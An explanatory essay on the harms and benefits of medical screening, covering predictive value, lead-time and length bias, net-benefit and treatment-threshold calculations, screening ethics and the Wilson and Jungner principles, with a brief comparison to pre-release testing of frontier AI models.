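# What medical screening controversies teach about imperfect tests, and how far the lessons apply to frontier AI testing

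## How can testing healthy people harm them?

Screening means testing people without symptoms to find a condition early enough to change its course. Examples include the mammogram, a breast X-ray that many health services offer women from middle age; the PSA blood test for prostate cancer; and the heel-prick blood test for newborns. Some screening programmes have prevented a great many deaths and disabilities. Others injured healthy people for years before anyone showed that they saved no lives, and doctors still argue about some of the largest. In its foreword, the WHO Regional Office for Europe's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) quotes a textbook by Raffle and Gray: "All screening programmes do harm." Raffle and Gray add that some also do good, and that some of those do more good than harm at a reasonable cost.

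### Screening and the investigation of symptoms

A woman of 60 finds a hard lump in her breast, and her doctor orders a mammogram to find out what it is. She might have had the same X-ray without any symptoms, because her doctor invited her in for a check-up. *Primum Non Nocere and the Quality of Evidence* (Ewart, 2000), a family physician's essay on the ethics of screening, gives this example. Only the check-up mammogram is screening. The woman with the lump has a fairly high chance of being ill and came to ask for help, whereas the screened woman is almost certainly well and her doctor approached her. If the screened woman has treatment as a result, nobody will ever know whether it helped her, because the benefit shows up only in statistics about large groups. The benefit also tends to come years later, while the costs and injuries are immediate.

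Ewart argues that these differences raise the standard of proof. Harm from investigating a symptom mostly falls on people who are already ill, whereas harm from screening mostly falls on healthy people, who have more to lose and did not ask for help. He borrows the courts' standards to explain the difference. A doctor may act on the balance of probabilities for a patient with symptoms, as in a civil case, but screening needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The epidemiologists Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland had made the same point in 1971, in a passage reprinted in *Earlier is not necessarily better* (Evans, Thornton and Chalmers, 2011). They argued that a doctor whom a patient asks for help does the best possible and is not responsible for gaps in medical knowledge, but a doctor who starts the encounter should have "conclusive evidence that screening can alter the natural history of the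 disease", meaning how it develops if nothing is done.

Under this strict standard, some people will die while a useful programme is delayed for lack of proof. Ewart gives the duty not to harm more weight than the duty to help, and on that view the delay is usually justified. Someone who only adds up lives saved and lost would accept weaker evidence.

Ewart also distinguishes the screening test from the screening programme, which includes the cascade of further tests and treatments that a result sets off. An abnormal mammogram, for example, may lead to a biopsy, then surgery, radiotherapy or drugs. The test can't cure anyone by itself. Its own risks are often trivial, and Ewart thinks this is one reason doctors came to assume that even a tiny benefit must outweigh them.

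### What a positive result means

Two numbers describe how accurate a test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. But someone who tests positive wants to know how likely the result is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the condition.

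Take 10,000 people, of whom 1%, or 100, have a disease. A test with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them and misses 10. If its specificity is 95%, it clears 9,405 of the 9,900 people without the disease and wrongly flags the other 495. So 585 people receive a positive result and 90 of them are ill, which is about 15%. More than five in six of the alarms are false, and this from a test that most people would call accurate. Among 10,000 people of whom 10% have the disease, the same test does far better:

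| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 90 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |
| False positives | 495 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 67% |

As a formula:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When a condition is rare, healthy people outnumber the ill so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than true ones. Better sensitivity hardly helps. At 1% prevalence, a test that missed nobody would flag all 100 ill people and the same 495 healthy ones, raising the predictive value only to 17%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would instead cut the false positives to 99 and lift the predictive value to 48%. In practice, improving either sensitivity or specificity usually worsens the other.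 Many tests measure a quantity, so someone must choose the level that counts as abnormal, and a cut-off that catches more ill people also flags more healthy ones.

People with symptoms are more likely to have the disease before testing, so a test can work well in a clinic but poorly for screening healthy people. A negative result is also less reassuring than it seems. At 1% prevalence, it lowers a person's chance of having the disease from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Heidi Malm, whom Ewart quotes, called this the "trivial benefit" of learning that one does not have a disease one had no reason to suspect.

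### Four kinds of harm

The 495 people in the example are false positives, meaning they tested positive but do not have the condition. Most of the harm to them comes from the cascade. They wait and worry, and they undergo investigations that carry risks, such as a perforated bowel after a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine. They also take up appointments. The WHO Regional Office for Europe warns that false positives can add pressure to diagnostic services that are already stretched, and patients with symptoms depend on the same services.

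False negatives are the 10 ill people whom the test misses. Without screening, they would have gone undiagnosed for the time being anyway. But the test can leave them worse off than no test would have through false reassurance, when a clean result persuades them or their doctor to dismiss a symptom that would otherwise have led to a prompt diagnosis.

The test itself can also cause harm. Mammography is uncomfortable and exposes the breast to a small dose of radiation. When colonoscopy is the screening test, it occasionally tears a healthy bowel. These harms are mostly slight or rare, but everyone who takes the test runs the risk.

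Overdiagnosis is the correct finding of a condition that would never have caused symptoms or death. It is harder to grasp than a false positive because the patient does have the condition. In *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, Welch and Black (2010) stress that an overdiagnosed patient has a tumour that meets the pathologist's criteria for cancer. Some cancers kill quickly and some only after many years, but others stop growing, shrink, or grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. Whether a cancer is overdiagnosed depends on its growth rate, its size at detection and the patient's other risks of dying. Even a fast-growing cancer can be overdiagnosed if a scan finds it when it is minute, in a patient who is likely to die soon of something else.

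Autopsies suggest that screening could find a lot of harmless cancer. In a Finnish study that Welch and Black describe, Harach and colleagues sliced the thyroid glands from 101 autopsies at 2.5-millimetre intervals and found at least one papillary cancer in 36% of them. Many of the tumours were narrower than that, and the researchers reckoned that thin enough slices would show one in nearly everybody. Welch and Black put the lifetime risk of dying from thyroid cancer, or of having it spread to other organs, at about 0.1%.

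A doctor cannot tell at the time of diagnosis which patients are overdiagnosed. Overdiagnosis is proved in an individual case only if the patient is never treated and later dies of something else. Doctors therefore treat nearly everyone, and treatment can only harm those who are overdiagnosed. Few members of the public have heard of the problem. The *Survey of public definitions of the term ‘overdiagnosis’ in the UK* found that fewer than 8% of respondents who had come across the word before gave a meaning consistent with it, and fewer than 1% of the rest did.

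### Why survival figures mislead

People who promote screening often cite the survival rate, the share of patients still alive a set time after diagnosis, such as five years. This rate can rise steeply even when screening saves no one, though it can be mistaken for a count of lives saved.

The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* describes a hypothetical man who is diagnosed with lung cancer at 67, after developing a cough, and dies of it at 70. Five-year survival among patients like him is 0%. If screening had found the cancer when he was 60 but treatment had achieved nothing, he would still have died at 70. Five-year survival among such patients would then be 100%, even though they lived no longer. The seven years between the earlier and later diagnoses are called the lead time.

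Length bias would remain even if researchers could subtract the lead time exactly. Suppose that each year 100 people in a city develop a slow tumour, which a scan can detect for four years before it causes symptoms, and another 100 develop a fast one, detectable for only six months. On the day a scanning van arrives, there are 400 slow tumours to find and 50 fast ones. Suppose also that slow tumours kill one patient in five and fast tumours four in five, no matter how or when they are treated. Of the 450 patients the van finds, 330, or 73%, will not die of their cancer. Among patients diagnosed from symptoms in a city with no van, the figure is 50%. The van's figure is higher because most of the tumours it finds are slow, not because scanning saved anyone. *The screening mammography paradox* compares this to reaching into a new bag of potato chips, where the chip you pull out is likely to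 be big.

Overdiagnosis is an extreme form of length bias, and it can inflate survival rates even further. In another of the National Cancer Institute's hypothetical examples, 1,000 people have a progressive cancer and 400 of them are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40%. If screening also finds 2,000 people with cancers that would never have harmed them, 2,400 of the 3,000 patients are alive after five years. The survival rate rises to 80%, although the same 600 people have died.

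The share of cancers found early is also an unreliable measure of screening's success. Cirillo (2024) points out in *Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection* that this share can rise without any fall in the number of cancers found late. If a region has 100 early and 100 late cancers a year, and screening finds another 200 harmless early ones, the early share rises from 50% to 75%, but 100 people a year are still diagnosed with advanced disease.

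Doctors misread these figures too. The National Cancer Institute describes a survey in which Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and their collaborators showed 412 general and family physicians the results of two imaginary screening tests. Better five-year survival was taken as proof that a test saves lives by 76% of the doctors, almost as many as the 81% who took lower mortality as proof. They were three times as likely to recommend the test with the survival figures as the one with the mortality figures.

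Japan built a national programme on evidence of this kind. From 1985 it screened infants at six months for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, with a cheap urine test. Evans and colleagues report that the first three years produced 337 diagnoses and that 97% of those children were alive in 1990. But neuroblastoma sometimes disappears without treatment. When Japanese doctors offered the parents of 17 infants with small tumours the choice of watching and waiting, the parents of 11 accepted, and Welch and Black record that all 11 tumours regressed. Large studies in Canada and Germany, covering about three million children, found that screening did not reduce deaths from the disease and that surgery and chemotherapy had harmed some children without benefiting them. Japan stopped screening in 2004. New South Wales had planned to copy the programme in the 1980s. Then an Australian specialist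 recalculated the early Japanese results from each child's date of birth instead of the date of diagnosis. The screened children no longer showed any advantage, and the state dropped its plan.

### Why trials have to count deaths

Comparing death rates instead of survival removes the distortions that come from counting from the moment of diagnosis, but researchers still have to choose whom to compare. People who accept an invitation to screening tend to be healthier and more careful than people who ignore it, and would probably live longer even if the test were worthless. Comparing one decade with the next mixes the effect of screening with that of better treatment. A randomised trial deals with both problems. Researchers offer screening to people chosen at random, then count deaths in each whole group, including people who declined the test and people who were never diagnosed. Because the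 groups are fixed before the first scan, neither earlier diagnoses nor extra diagnoses of harmless disease can change the number of people in each group.

The Mayo Lung Project, a trial in 9,211 male smokers that began in 1971, shows that better survival after diagnosis need not mean fewer deaths. Researchers offered one group a chest X-ray and a sputum test every four months for six years, and only advised the other group, on joining, to have both tests once a year. *Lung Cancer Mortality in the Mayo Lung Project* (Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues, 2000) followed the men for a median of 20.5 years. Among men diagnosed with lung cancer by mid-1983, five-year survival was 35% in the screened group and 19% in the other. Yet lung cancer killed 4.4 men per 1,000 per year in the screened group and 3.9 in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

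The trial also let researchers estimate overdiagnosis. If screening had only made diagnoses earlier, the comparison group should have caught up as its own cancers began to cause symptoms. By mid-1983 it had 160 cases, compared with 206 in the screened group. Welch and Black attribute the 46 extra cases to overdiagnosis, which would mean that about half of the 90 cancers detected by the screening tests were overdiagnosed.

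Trials have weaknesses too. Most of the men in the Mayo comparison group had chest X-rays anyway, which would shrink any real difference between the groups, and the margin of error runs from a 5% reduction in lung cancer deaths to a 30% increase. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from frequent X-rays over occasional ones, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Any one cancer kills only a small share of a population, so even a good programme saves few lives per thousand people. A trial needs many participants and many years to detect that effect, and the test may be out of date by the time it finishes.

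People who test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, face the same kind of question before release. A dangerous capability evaluation checks whether a model that has not yet hurt anyone could give serious help towards grave harm, such as a biological attack. The evaluation can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Whether the testing does any good depends on what developers and governments do with the result.

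## When does an imperfect test do more good than harm?

Even when acting on a screening result helps some people, that good has to be set against harm to a much larger group who had nothing to gain. A short formula puts the two together:

Net benefit per person = p × Se × (g × B − o × Ho) − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × Hf − c

The first part covers people whose disease the test finds. If prevalence is p and sensitivity is Se, they make up p × Se of everyone tested. Early action changes the outcome for a fraction g of them, each of whom gains B. Another fraction, o, is overdiagnosed, and each of those people suffers Ho from treatment that could not help. The second part covers the healthy, who make up 1 − p of the group. A test with specificity Sp wrongly flags 1 − Sp of them, and each false alarm does an average harm of Hf through worry and follow-up. Everyone tested bears c, the cost of the test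 itself.

The idea is old. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* recounts that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce scored predictions in much the same way. He credited a profit for each correct alarm, deducted a loss for each false one, and divided the result by the number of cases.

The formula has no term for missed cases because it compares screening with no screening. Accounting for false reassurance means also subtracting p × (1 − Se) × Hr, where Hr is the average harm it causes per missed case. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives a fuller version for tuberculosis, with a separate value for each of the four possible results.

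### A worked example

The earlier test, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, finds 90 of the 100 ill people in a group of 10,000 and raises 495 false alarms. Suppose that early action changes the outcome for 10% of the detected cases and that 20% of them are overdiagnosed. Let B be 100 units, Ho 10, Hf 0.5 and c zero. If 100 units represent ten years of life, one unit is about five weeks, and a false alarm is as bad as losing two and a half weeks.

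Nine people gain 100 units each, or 900 in total. Eighteen overdiagnosed people lose 10 each, which leaves 720. The 495 false alarms subtract another 248, so the programme has a net benefit of about 472 units. Counting the other 63 detected cases as zero favours screening, since these people spend longer as patients without benefiting.

Now suppose follow-up is more harmful, so that a false alarm causes 2 units of harm instead of 0.5. The same test in the same people produces a net loss of 270 units. The break-even value of Hf is about 1.45. The table shows the results when other values change.

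| | Net gain from detected cases | Harm from false alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values (Hf = 0.5) | 720 | 248 | +472 |
| Early action never helps (g = 0) | −180 | 248 | −428 |
| Hf = 2 | 720 | 990 | −270 |
| Hf = 2, sensitivity 100% | 800 | 990 | −190 |
| Hf = 2, specificity 99% | 720 | 198 | +522 |
| Hf = 2, prevalence 5% | 3,600 | 950 | +2,650 |

The accuracy figures alone are not enough to decide whether to use this test. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in the first and third rows, yet only one of the programmes does more good than harm. Even a perfectly sensitive test would do net harm with the more harmful follow-up. A health service that found a less harmful way to check positive results, such as repeating a scan before resorting to a biopsy, could turn a net harm into a net benefit without changing the test.

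The second row shows a programme in which doctors treat what they find, but finding it early does not make the treatment more successful. If they did not act on the results at all, testing would bring cost and worry with no benefit. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, sets the rule that doctors should order a test only when its result could change the patient's care. For the test to be worthwhile, that change must also benefit the patient.

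Screening only people at higher risk can also reverse the result. With Hf at 2, screening breaks even at a prevalence of about 1.4%, and at 5% it does a great deal of good. The gain may be smaller than the table shows, because people at high risk of one disease often have others. They may have fewer years to gain from treatment and may tolerate a biopsy or an operation badly, so B can fall and Hf can rise as p rises.

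Small burdens of testing also matter, because everyone tested bears them. The starting programme gains 472 units, which is less than 0.05 units per person tested. On the scale used here, a burden equivalent to losing two days of life per participant would cancel the whole benefit.

Whoever runs the programme can also move the cut-off for a positive result. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* works through a case in which finding the disease early adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away 0.05 years. At 10% prevalence, the best cut-off gives 80% sensitivity and 83% specificity. At 1% prevalence, the best cut-off is much stricter, with 42% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If 10,000 people at 1% prevalence had the test with the laxer cut-off, they would gain 40 years of life from detected cases and lose 84 to false positives. With the stricter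 one, they would gain 21 years and lose about 5, so it is better for this group even though it misses more than half of the cases.

### When a result justifies treatment

Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, had worked out a related rule for treating individual patients in 1975. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease can treat, which helps if the disease is present and does harm if it is not. The two balance at a certain probability of disease, the treatment threshold:

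Treatment threshold = harm of treating a healthy person ÷ (harm of treating a healthy person + gain from treating an ill one)

If the harm and the gain are equal, the threshold is 50%. It is much lower for a safe and effective treatment, and *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* puts it below 10% for antibiotics in pneumonia. It also describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many doctors would give these patients anti-clotting drugs even if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%. At the other extreme, *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before they start chemotherapy.

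The threshold someone chooses also shows how they weigh two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would agree to a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The same reasoning applies to screening. In the worked example, each detected case brings an average net gain of 8 units, 10 from early action minus 2 for overdiagnosis. If a false alarm does 2 units of harm, the treatment threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20%, so a positive result is worth following up only if its chance of being correct is above 20%. Acting on positive results therefore does more harm than good at 1% prevalence, where only 15% of them are correct, but more good than harm at 5% prevalence, where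 49% are. If testing involves no harm or expense, a screening programme does net good exactly when its positive predictive value is above the treatment threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two more thresholds for deciding whether to test at all. A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, and the test's own risks narrow that range. With Hf at 2, the test in the worked example has a lower threshold of about 1.4%, because a positive result in anyone at lower risk still leaves the probability of disease under 20%. The upper threshold is about 70%, because even a negative result in anyone at higher risk leaves the probability above 20%.

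Heart disease provides a real example near the top of the range. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a patient with typical angina, a chest pain brought on by exertion, has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. A normal exercise test lowers that only to 76%, and most doctors would treat at 76% anyway. In screening, the chance of disease is more likely to be below the lower threshold than above the upper one, because so few of the people tested are ill.

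The 1975 model rests on assumptions that fit sick patients better than healthy ones. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi) lists them: the patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and anyone with the illness is worse off without that treatment. Overdiagnosis violates the last assumption. In the worked example, a doctor who credited every detected case with the full 100 units of benefit would set the threshold at 2%, a tenth of its proper value, and would mistake a harmful programme for a good one.

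### Can one person's gain make up for another's loss?

The total of +472 doesn't show how the benefits and harms are distributed. Nine people benefit greatly, 18 go through unnecessary treatment, and 495 have a false alarm. *Are benefits and harms in mammography screening given equal attention* quotes a 2002 World Health Organization report, which said of women who have no breast cancer when they are screened that "they can only be harmed".

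In *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening*, the philosopher Stephen John (2026) thinks this is a problem even for programmes that work. He points out that doctors may not normally inflict uncompensated harm on one patient to help another, which screening seems to do. He also observes that researchers trained in clinical medicine, with its tradition of doing no harm, tend to be much more sceptical of screening than epidemiologists who think in terms of total outcomes.

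Screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery that can burst, saves some people and harms others. Carter (2017), in *Overdiagnosis, ethics, and trolley problems*, cites estimates for 10,000 men invited to screening. Over 13 to 15 years, about 46 avoid death from a burst aneurysm. Another 176 begin lifelong monitoring they do not need, 37 of them have unnecessary surgery, and one or two die from it. The programme is clearly a success if we count only deaths, but that standard would also favour a surgeon who killed one passer-by and used the organs to save five patients, which almost everyone condemns.

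Carter compares such cases with a runaway tram that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. About 90% of people find throwing the switch acceptable, possibly because they judge harm less severely when it is a side effect than when it is intended. Deaths from aneurysm surgery are also side effects, which makes screening more like throwing the switch than like the surgeon's case. But people may also object more to putting someone new at risk than to choosing among people already in danger, which counts against screening healthy people. Carter warns that these common reactions don't prove what is right.

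John himself judges a programme by each person's prospects beforehand. A householder whose house never burns down loses money on fire insurance, but was still sensible to buy it. Similarly, nobody in the worked example knows in advance whether they will be one of the nine or one of the 495. Each person has a 0.09% chance of gaining 100 units, a 0.18% chance of losing 10 and a 5% chance of losing half a unit, which is a gamble worth taking. In *“First, do no harm”?* John develops this into a principle he calls "ex-ante Do No Harm", under which we judge a policy by how it affects each individual's chances in advance, not by who is hurt in the end.

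This is a stricter requirement than a positive total. Suppose that half of the 10,000 people have a 1.8% risk of being ill and the other half 0.2%, and that a simple questionnaire can tell them apart. The total for screening everyone is still +472 units, but the high-risk half can expect to gain 525 and the low-risk half to lose 53, so each person in the low-risk half can expect to be worse off if invited. The principle and the arithmetic both favour inviting only the high-risk half. But a person's estimated risk depends on what the doctor knows and which group the doctor puts them in, and John devotes part of his paper to the worry that such estimates are too subjective. He also accepts that many philosophers would give some weight to the people who end up harmed, however good their chances were.

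Another reply is that the participants agreed to take part. Elton (2020), in *Do No Harm in cancer screening programmes*, doubts that this agreement is worth as much as it seems. People tend to assume that a medical invitation is meant for their own benefit when it is meant for the population's, and an invitation from a medical authority pressures them to accept. Elton proposes that the invitation explain both problems, which would help with the misunderstanding but perhaps less with the pressure. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, add that relying on consent leaves patients to work through statistics that experts dispute.

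Rogers and colleagues turn instead to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. He requires that the exposure be part of a practice that seeks justice and works to the person's advantage. The person must also accept the practice and have as much say over the risk as everyone else can have without losing the benefits. Rogers and colleagues apply these conditions to an ideal breast screening service, free and backed by good treatment. The service meets the justice condition, at least in principle, but it is unclear whether it works to each woman's advantage. It fails on acceptance because few women know about overdiagnosis, and on influence because experts design it. The lack of influence is weak evidence against screening, since Rogers and colleagues concede that citizens have little formal influence even over traffic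 law, an example adapted from Hansson's own example of driving. The lack of acceptance is more serious, and a health service could do something about it.

Choosing a unit of harm is also difficult. Rogers and colleagues doubt that any single scale can adequately measure a death, a needless mastectomy and a month of worry, and John notes that people may disagree about whether anxiety should count at all. Break-even values reduce this problem. In the worked example, nobody needs to know the exact harm of a false alarm, only whether it is worse than losing about seven and a half weeks of life. If nearly everyone says it isn't, false alarms are not a reason to reject the programme. If sensible people disagree, a health service has a reason to leave the choice to each person it invites.

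A decision not to screen also leaves some people worse off, so refusing to add up gains and losses does not avoid the problem. In the worked example, these are the nine people whom early action would have helped. Someone who thinks it worse to injure a healthy person than to fail to save an ill one can accept that loss, but has to say how much worse. Carter advises a government that closes a programme to admit publicly that a few people will be worse off, and to make sure that they get the best treatment available when their disease appears.

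## What should be known before a screening programme starts?

When someone first proposes a screening programme, most of the quantities in the net-benefit formula are unknown. Nobody has measured how often earlier treatment helps or how much harm the false alarms do, and a trial to measure them takes years. Health services therefore check a proposal against a list of conditions before they commit to it. The best-known list is the ten principles in Wilson and Jungner's (1968) *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a report for the World Health Organization (WHO).

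### Where the principles came from

American health departments had been testing large groups for several diseases at once since the late 1940s, and Britain's Ministry of Health wanted to know how far to believe the claims made for this mass screening. In 1962 Max Wilson, a medical officer at the ministry, toured North America on a WHO fellowship and met 97 specialists. He learned that after nearly 15 years nobody had managed to work out whether mass screening did any good, because the people tested moved away, they were not typical of the population, and private doctors handled their follow-up (Hall, 2020, *Max Wilson and the Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*).

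In July 1965 Wilson presented ten requirements for screening at a meeting in Oxford. Gunnar Jungner, a clinical chemist from Gothenburg who was working on automated blood tests, spoke at the same meeting. A senior WHO official then asked the two men for a short paper on early detection, which became a book.

In *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, Schielen (2025) traces six of the ten principles to American papers published between 1949 and 1961. One of those papers, from 1955, already had ten criteria. Schielen also estimates that a third of the WHO report reproduces other publications and that Wilson probably wrote nearly all of it. He made these estimates alone and calls them only indicative.

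### The ten principles

Wilson and Jungner explained each principle, usually with an example of what goes wrong without it.

1. The disease should be an important problem. Otherwise a programme puts healthy people through tests for the sake of something trivial. An important disease need not be common. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, is extremely rare, but the consequences are very serious unless doctors find and treat it very early in life.
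2. Doctors should have an accepted treatment. Without one, screening gives people bad news and nothing else. Wilson and Jungner thought this was perhaps the most important principle. They doubted that mass screening for lung cancer was useful, because at least one survey had found that patients diagnosed by X-ray before they reported symptoms did little better than the rest.
3. Services for diagnosis and treatment should be available. A programme that lacks them finds people who need care and then fails to provide it.
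4. The disease should have a recognisable stage before symptoms appear, or while they are still slight. If it has none, there is nothing to find early. Multiple sclerosis, as doctors understood it in 1968, was an example.
5. There should be a suitable test. The danger is a test too inaccurate, slow or unpleasant for mass use. Doctors looked for the eye disease glaucoma by measuring pressure inside the eye, but one survey had found as many glaucoma patients with normal pressure as with raised pressure.
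6. People should find the test acceptable, because a test they avoid cannot help them. In one Maryland county, nearly 80% of women accepted a device for collecting their own cervical sample, more than accepted a conventional smear.
7. Researchers should understand the natural history of the disease. If they don't, doctors may treat harmless variations as early illness. In one survey about 16% of adults had diabetes by a common blood-sugar criterion, and nobody knew whether treating the borderline cases would help them.
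8. Doctors should agree in advance whom to treat. Otherwise one person with a borderline result may start years of treatment while another with the same result gets none. Wilson and Jungner saw a particular risk where a programme sent doubtful results to family doctors who had played no part in planning it.
9. The cost, including diagnosis and treatment, should be in proportion to other medical spending. Otherwise screening may take money from people who are already ill. In 1960 a set of nine tests in Cortland County, New York, cost $14.55 a head. A British family doctor earned about $3 a year for all the care of one patient.
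10. Screening should continue indefinitely. A single campaign cannot find disease that begins after it ends, and it often attracts the people at least risk. When researchers in Baltimore offered screening to a sample of residents, only 29% came, and they were the ones less likely to need medical care.

The second principle requires that a treatment be accepted, but not that it be proven. Wilson and Jungner thought it reasonable to look for established diabetes because medical opinion favoured treating it, although they admitted that nobody knew whether early treatment changed the outlook. For borderline cases, however, they wanted randomised trials first, and wanted them done quickly, because once doctors routinely treat a condition, leaving a comparison group untreated seems unethical, and beliefs about the treatment pass into what they called "folklore". They feared that this was about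 to happen with mildly raised blood pressure.

Wilson and Jungner would tolerate a fairly high rate of false positives as long as the test missed very few cases. That is sensible when follow-up is harmless, but not when a false alarm leads to a risky biopsy. Both versions of the programme in the earlier worked example, the one that gains 472 units and the one that loses 270, could satisfy all ten principles. The two versions differ only in how much harm a false alarm does, and none of the principles deals with that directly. The principles also don't require evidence that screening reduces illness or deaths, although Wilson and Jungner listed this among the main points of the early American papers.

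### What later lists added

Other authors tried to fill these gaps. *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2008) collected more than 50 lists of screening criteria from the previous 40 years, as part of a research project on genetic screening. Most of the criteria overlapped with the 1968 principles, and the paper condensed the new ones into another ten.

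Under these criteria, a programme should respond to a recognised need, and its organisers should define its objectives and target population at the start. It should have scientific evidence of effectiveness and combine education, testing, clinical care and management, with quality assurance to keep the risks low. It should protect informed choice, confidentiality and autonomy, and give everyone in the target population fair access. The organisers should plan its evaluation from the outset, because once a health service has invited everybody, it has no unscreened group left for comparison. The programme's overall benefits should outweigh its harms.

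This list comes from a three-page review article in the "Public health classics" series of WHO's journal, the *Bulletin*. It is not WHO's revision of the 1968 principles, although people often cite it as one. The first author worked at WHO, two others at a health technology agency in Quebec, and the fourth at a Montreal hospital. They present the list as a synthesis of other people's proposals and never describe it as a WHO revision. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide from its European office, still sets out the 1968 principles. Those principles were never quite official policy either. WHO commissioned and published Wilson and Jungner's report, but with a notice that the authors alone were responsible for its views.

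Ten years later, *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process* (Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues, 2018) reported a more systematic search. It found 41 lists in English, including the original, with between 5 and 23 principles each. Most cited Wilson and Jungner, but few built on one another, and eight cited none of the others. Together the lists contained 367 distinct principles, which the researchers reduced to 12.

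Three of the 12 principles concern the disease: how common and serious it is, its natural history, and whom to screen. Another three concern the test, the meaning of its results, and what happens to people who test positive. The remaining six concern the programme as a whole: its infrastructure, coordination with the rest of the health service, ethics and acceptability, benefits and harms, economics, and quality control. Only three of Wilson and Jungner's ten principles dealt with the programme as a whole, compared with 46% of the 367 principles. The shift towards such principles began in the mid-1980s, as health services gained experience of running programmes.

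The 46% reflects what list-makers chose to write down, so it cannot show how often programmes fail for organisational reasons. Dobrow and colleagues also acknowledge that journals may be more likely to publish articles that propose changes to the original than articles that defend it. They invited 56 international experts to check the result, but only 18 took part in the first round and 12 in the second. None of those who took part thought anything was missing.

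The 2018 list calls for follow-up that alters the course of the disease and improves outcomes, whereas Wilson and Jungner's 1968 list required only an accepted treatment. But the 2018 principle on benefits and harms also accepts "ongoing studies" in place of existing evidence. A government could therefore start a programme while studies are still under way, then find it hard to stop if the results are disappointing.

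### How a screening committee uses its criteria

Many countries have an expert body that checks proposals against a list of this kind. Britain's is the UK National Screening Committee, which dates from 1996 and advises the health systems of the four UK countries. By 2015 it had 20 criteria, grouped under the condition, the test, the intervention, the programme and its implementation. The committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* spells out what the older principles left open. A condition can count as important because it is frequent, severe or both. Before screening starts, the health service should have done what it practicably can to prevent the disease by other cost-effective means.

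The committee takes suggestions for new programmes through open calls, and reviewers then compare the published research with the criteria. It usually reviewed each condition again every three years, or sooner if major new evidence appeared, according to UKHSA's *Welcome to screening* (2014). The committee's database covers over 100 conditions, but according to *Evidence and recommendations*, an official guide to the process, the committee recommends screening for just over 30.

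The UK National Screening Committee expects randomised trials wherever they are feasible, so a proposal with an accurate test for a serious disease can still fail for lack of evidence that finding the disease early helps anyone. The committee's *Evidence review criteria* makes some allowance for programmes aimed at high-risk groups, in which a trial may be impractical or unethical. The committee also weighs four ethical principles rather than adding up a score. Its *UK NSC ethical framework for screening* (2021) gives them equal importance but warns that they can conflict and that someone has to balance them.

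Other countries give their experts different powers. Sturdy, Miller and colleagues (2020) compare these powers in *Half a Century of Wilson & Jungner*, which grew out of a workshop of screening specialists from nine countries. In the Netherlands, organisers of population screening apply for a government licence, and the Health Council assesses the applications. In the United States, commercial insurers must cover a test if the Preventive Services Task Force gives it a high-grade recommendation. Canada's equivalent task force makes recommendations to clinicians, while Ontario's cancer agency advises the government and runs the province's programmes. Even a powerful committee generally can't stop doctors from offering a test to individual patients outside a programme.

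### Can a list of criteria settle the matter?

Critics complain that the principles are too vague to decide anything. Wilson and Jungner did not say how much researchers must know before they "adequately" understand a disease's natural history, or how many false positives a "suitable" test can produce. Apart from singling out treatment, they also did not say how much weight each principle should carry, so a committee cannot tell from the list whether a very good test makes up for a doubtful treatment, or whether failing one principle is enough to reject a proposal. The later requirement that benefits outweigh harms addresses the right question, but the committee must still work out whether a programme meets it.

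Vague principles allow countries to reach different decisions while all claiming to follow them. R. J. Pollitt, a specialist in newborn screening quoted by Andermann and colleagues, wrote in 2006 that the lack of even broad agreement between national policies was "extremely disturbing". He could find no generally accepted way of turning the principles into objective tools for decisions. *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* distinguishes principles, which state values, from criteria, which state what counts as satisfying them. Countries share the principles but write their own criteria, which partly explains why their policies differ. Strong pressure to relax the criteria for newborn screening adds to the differences.

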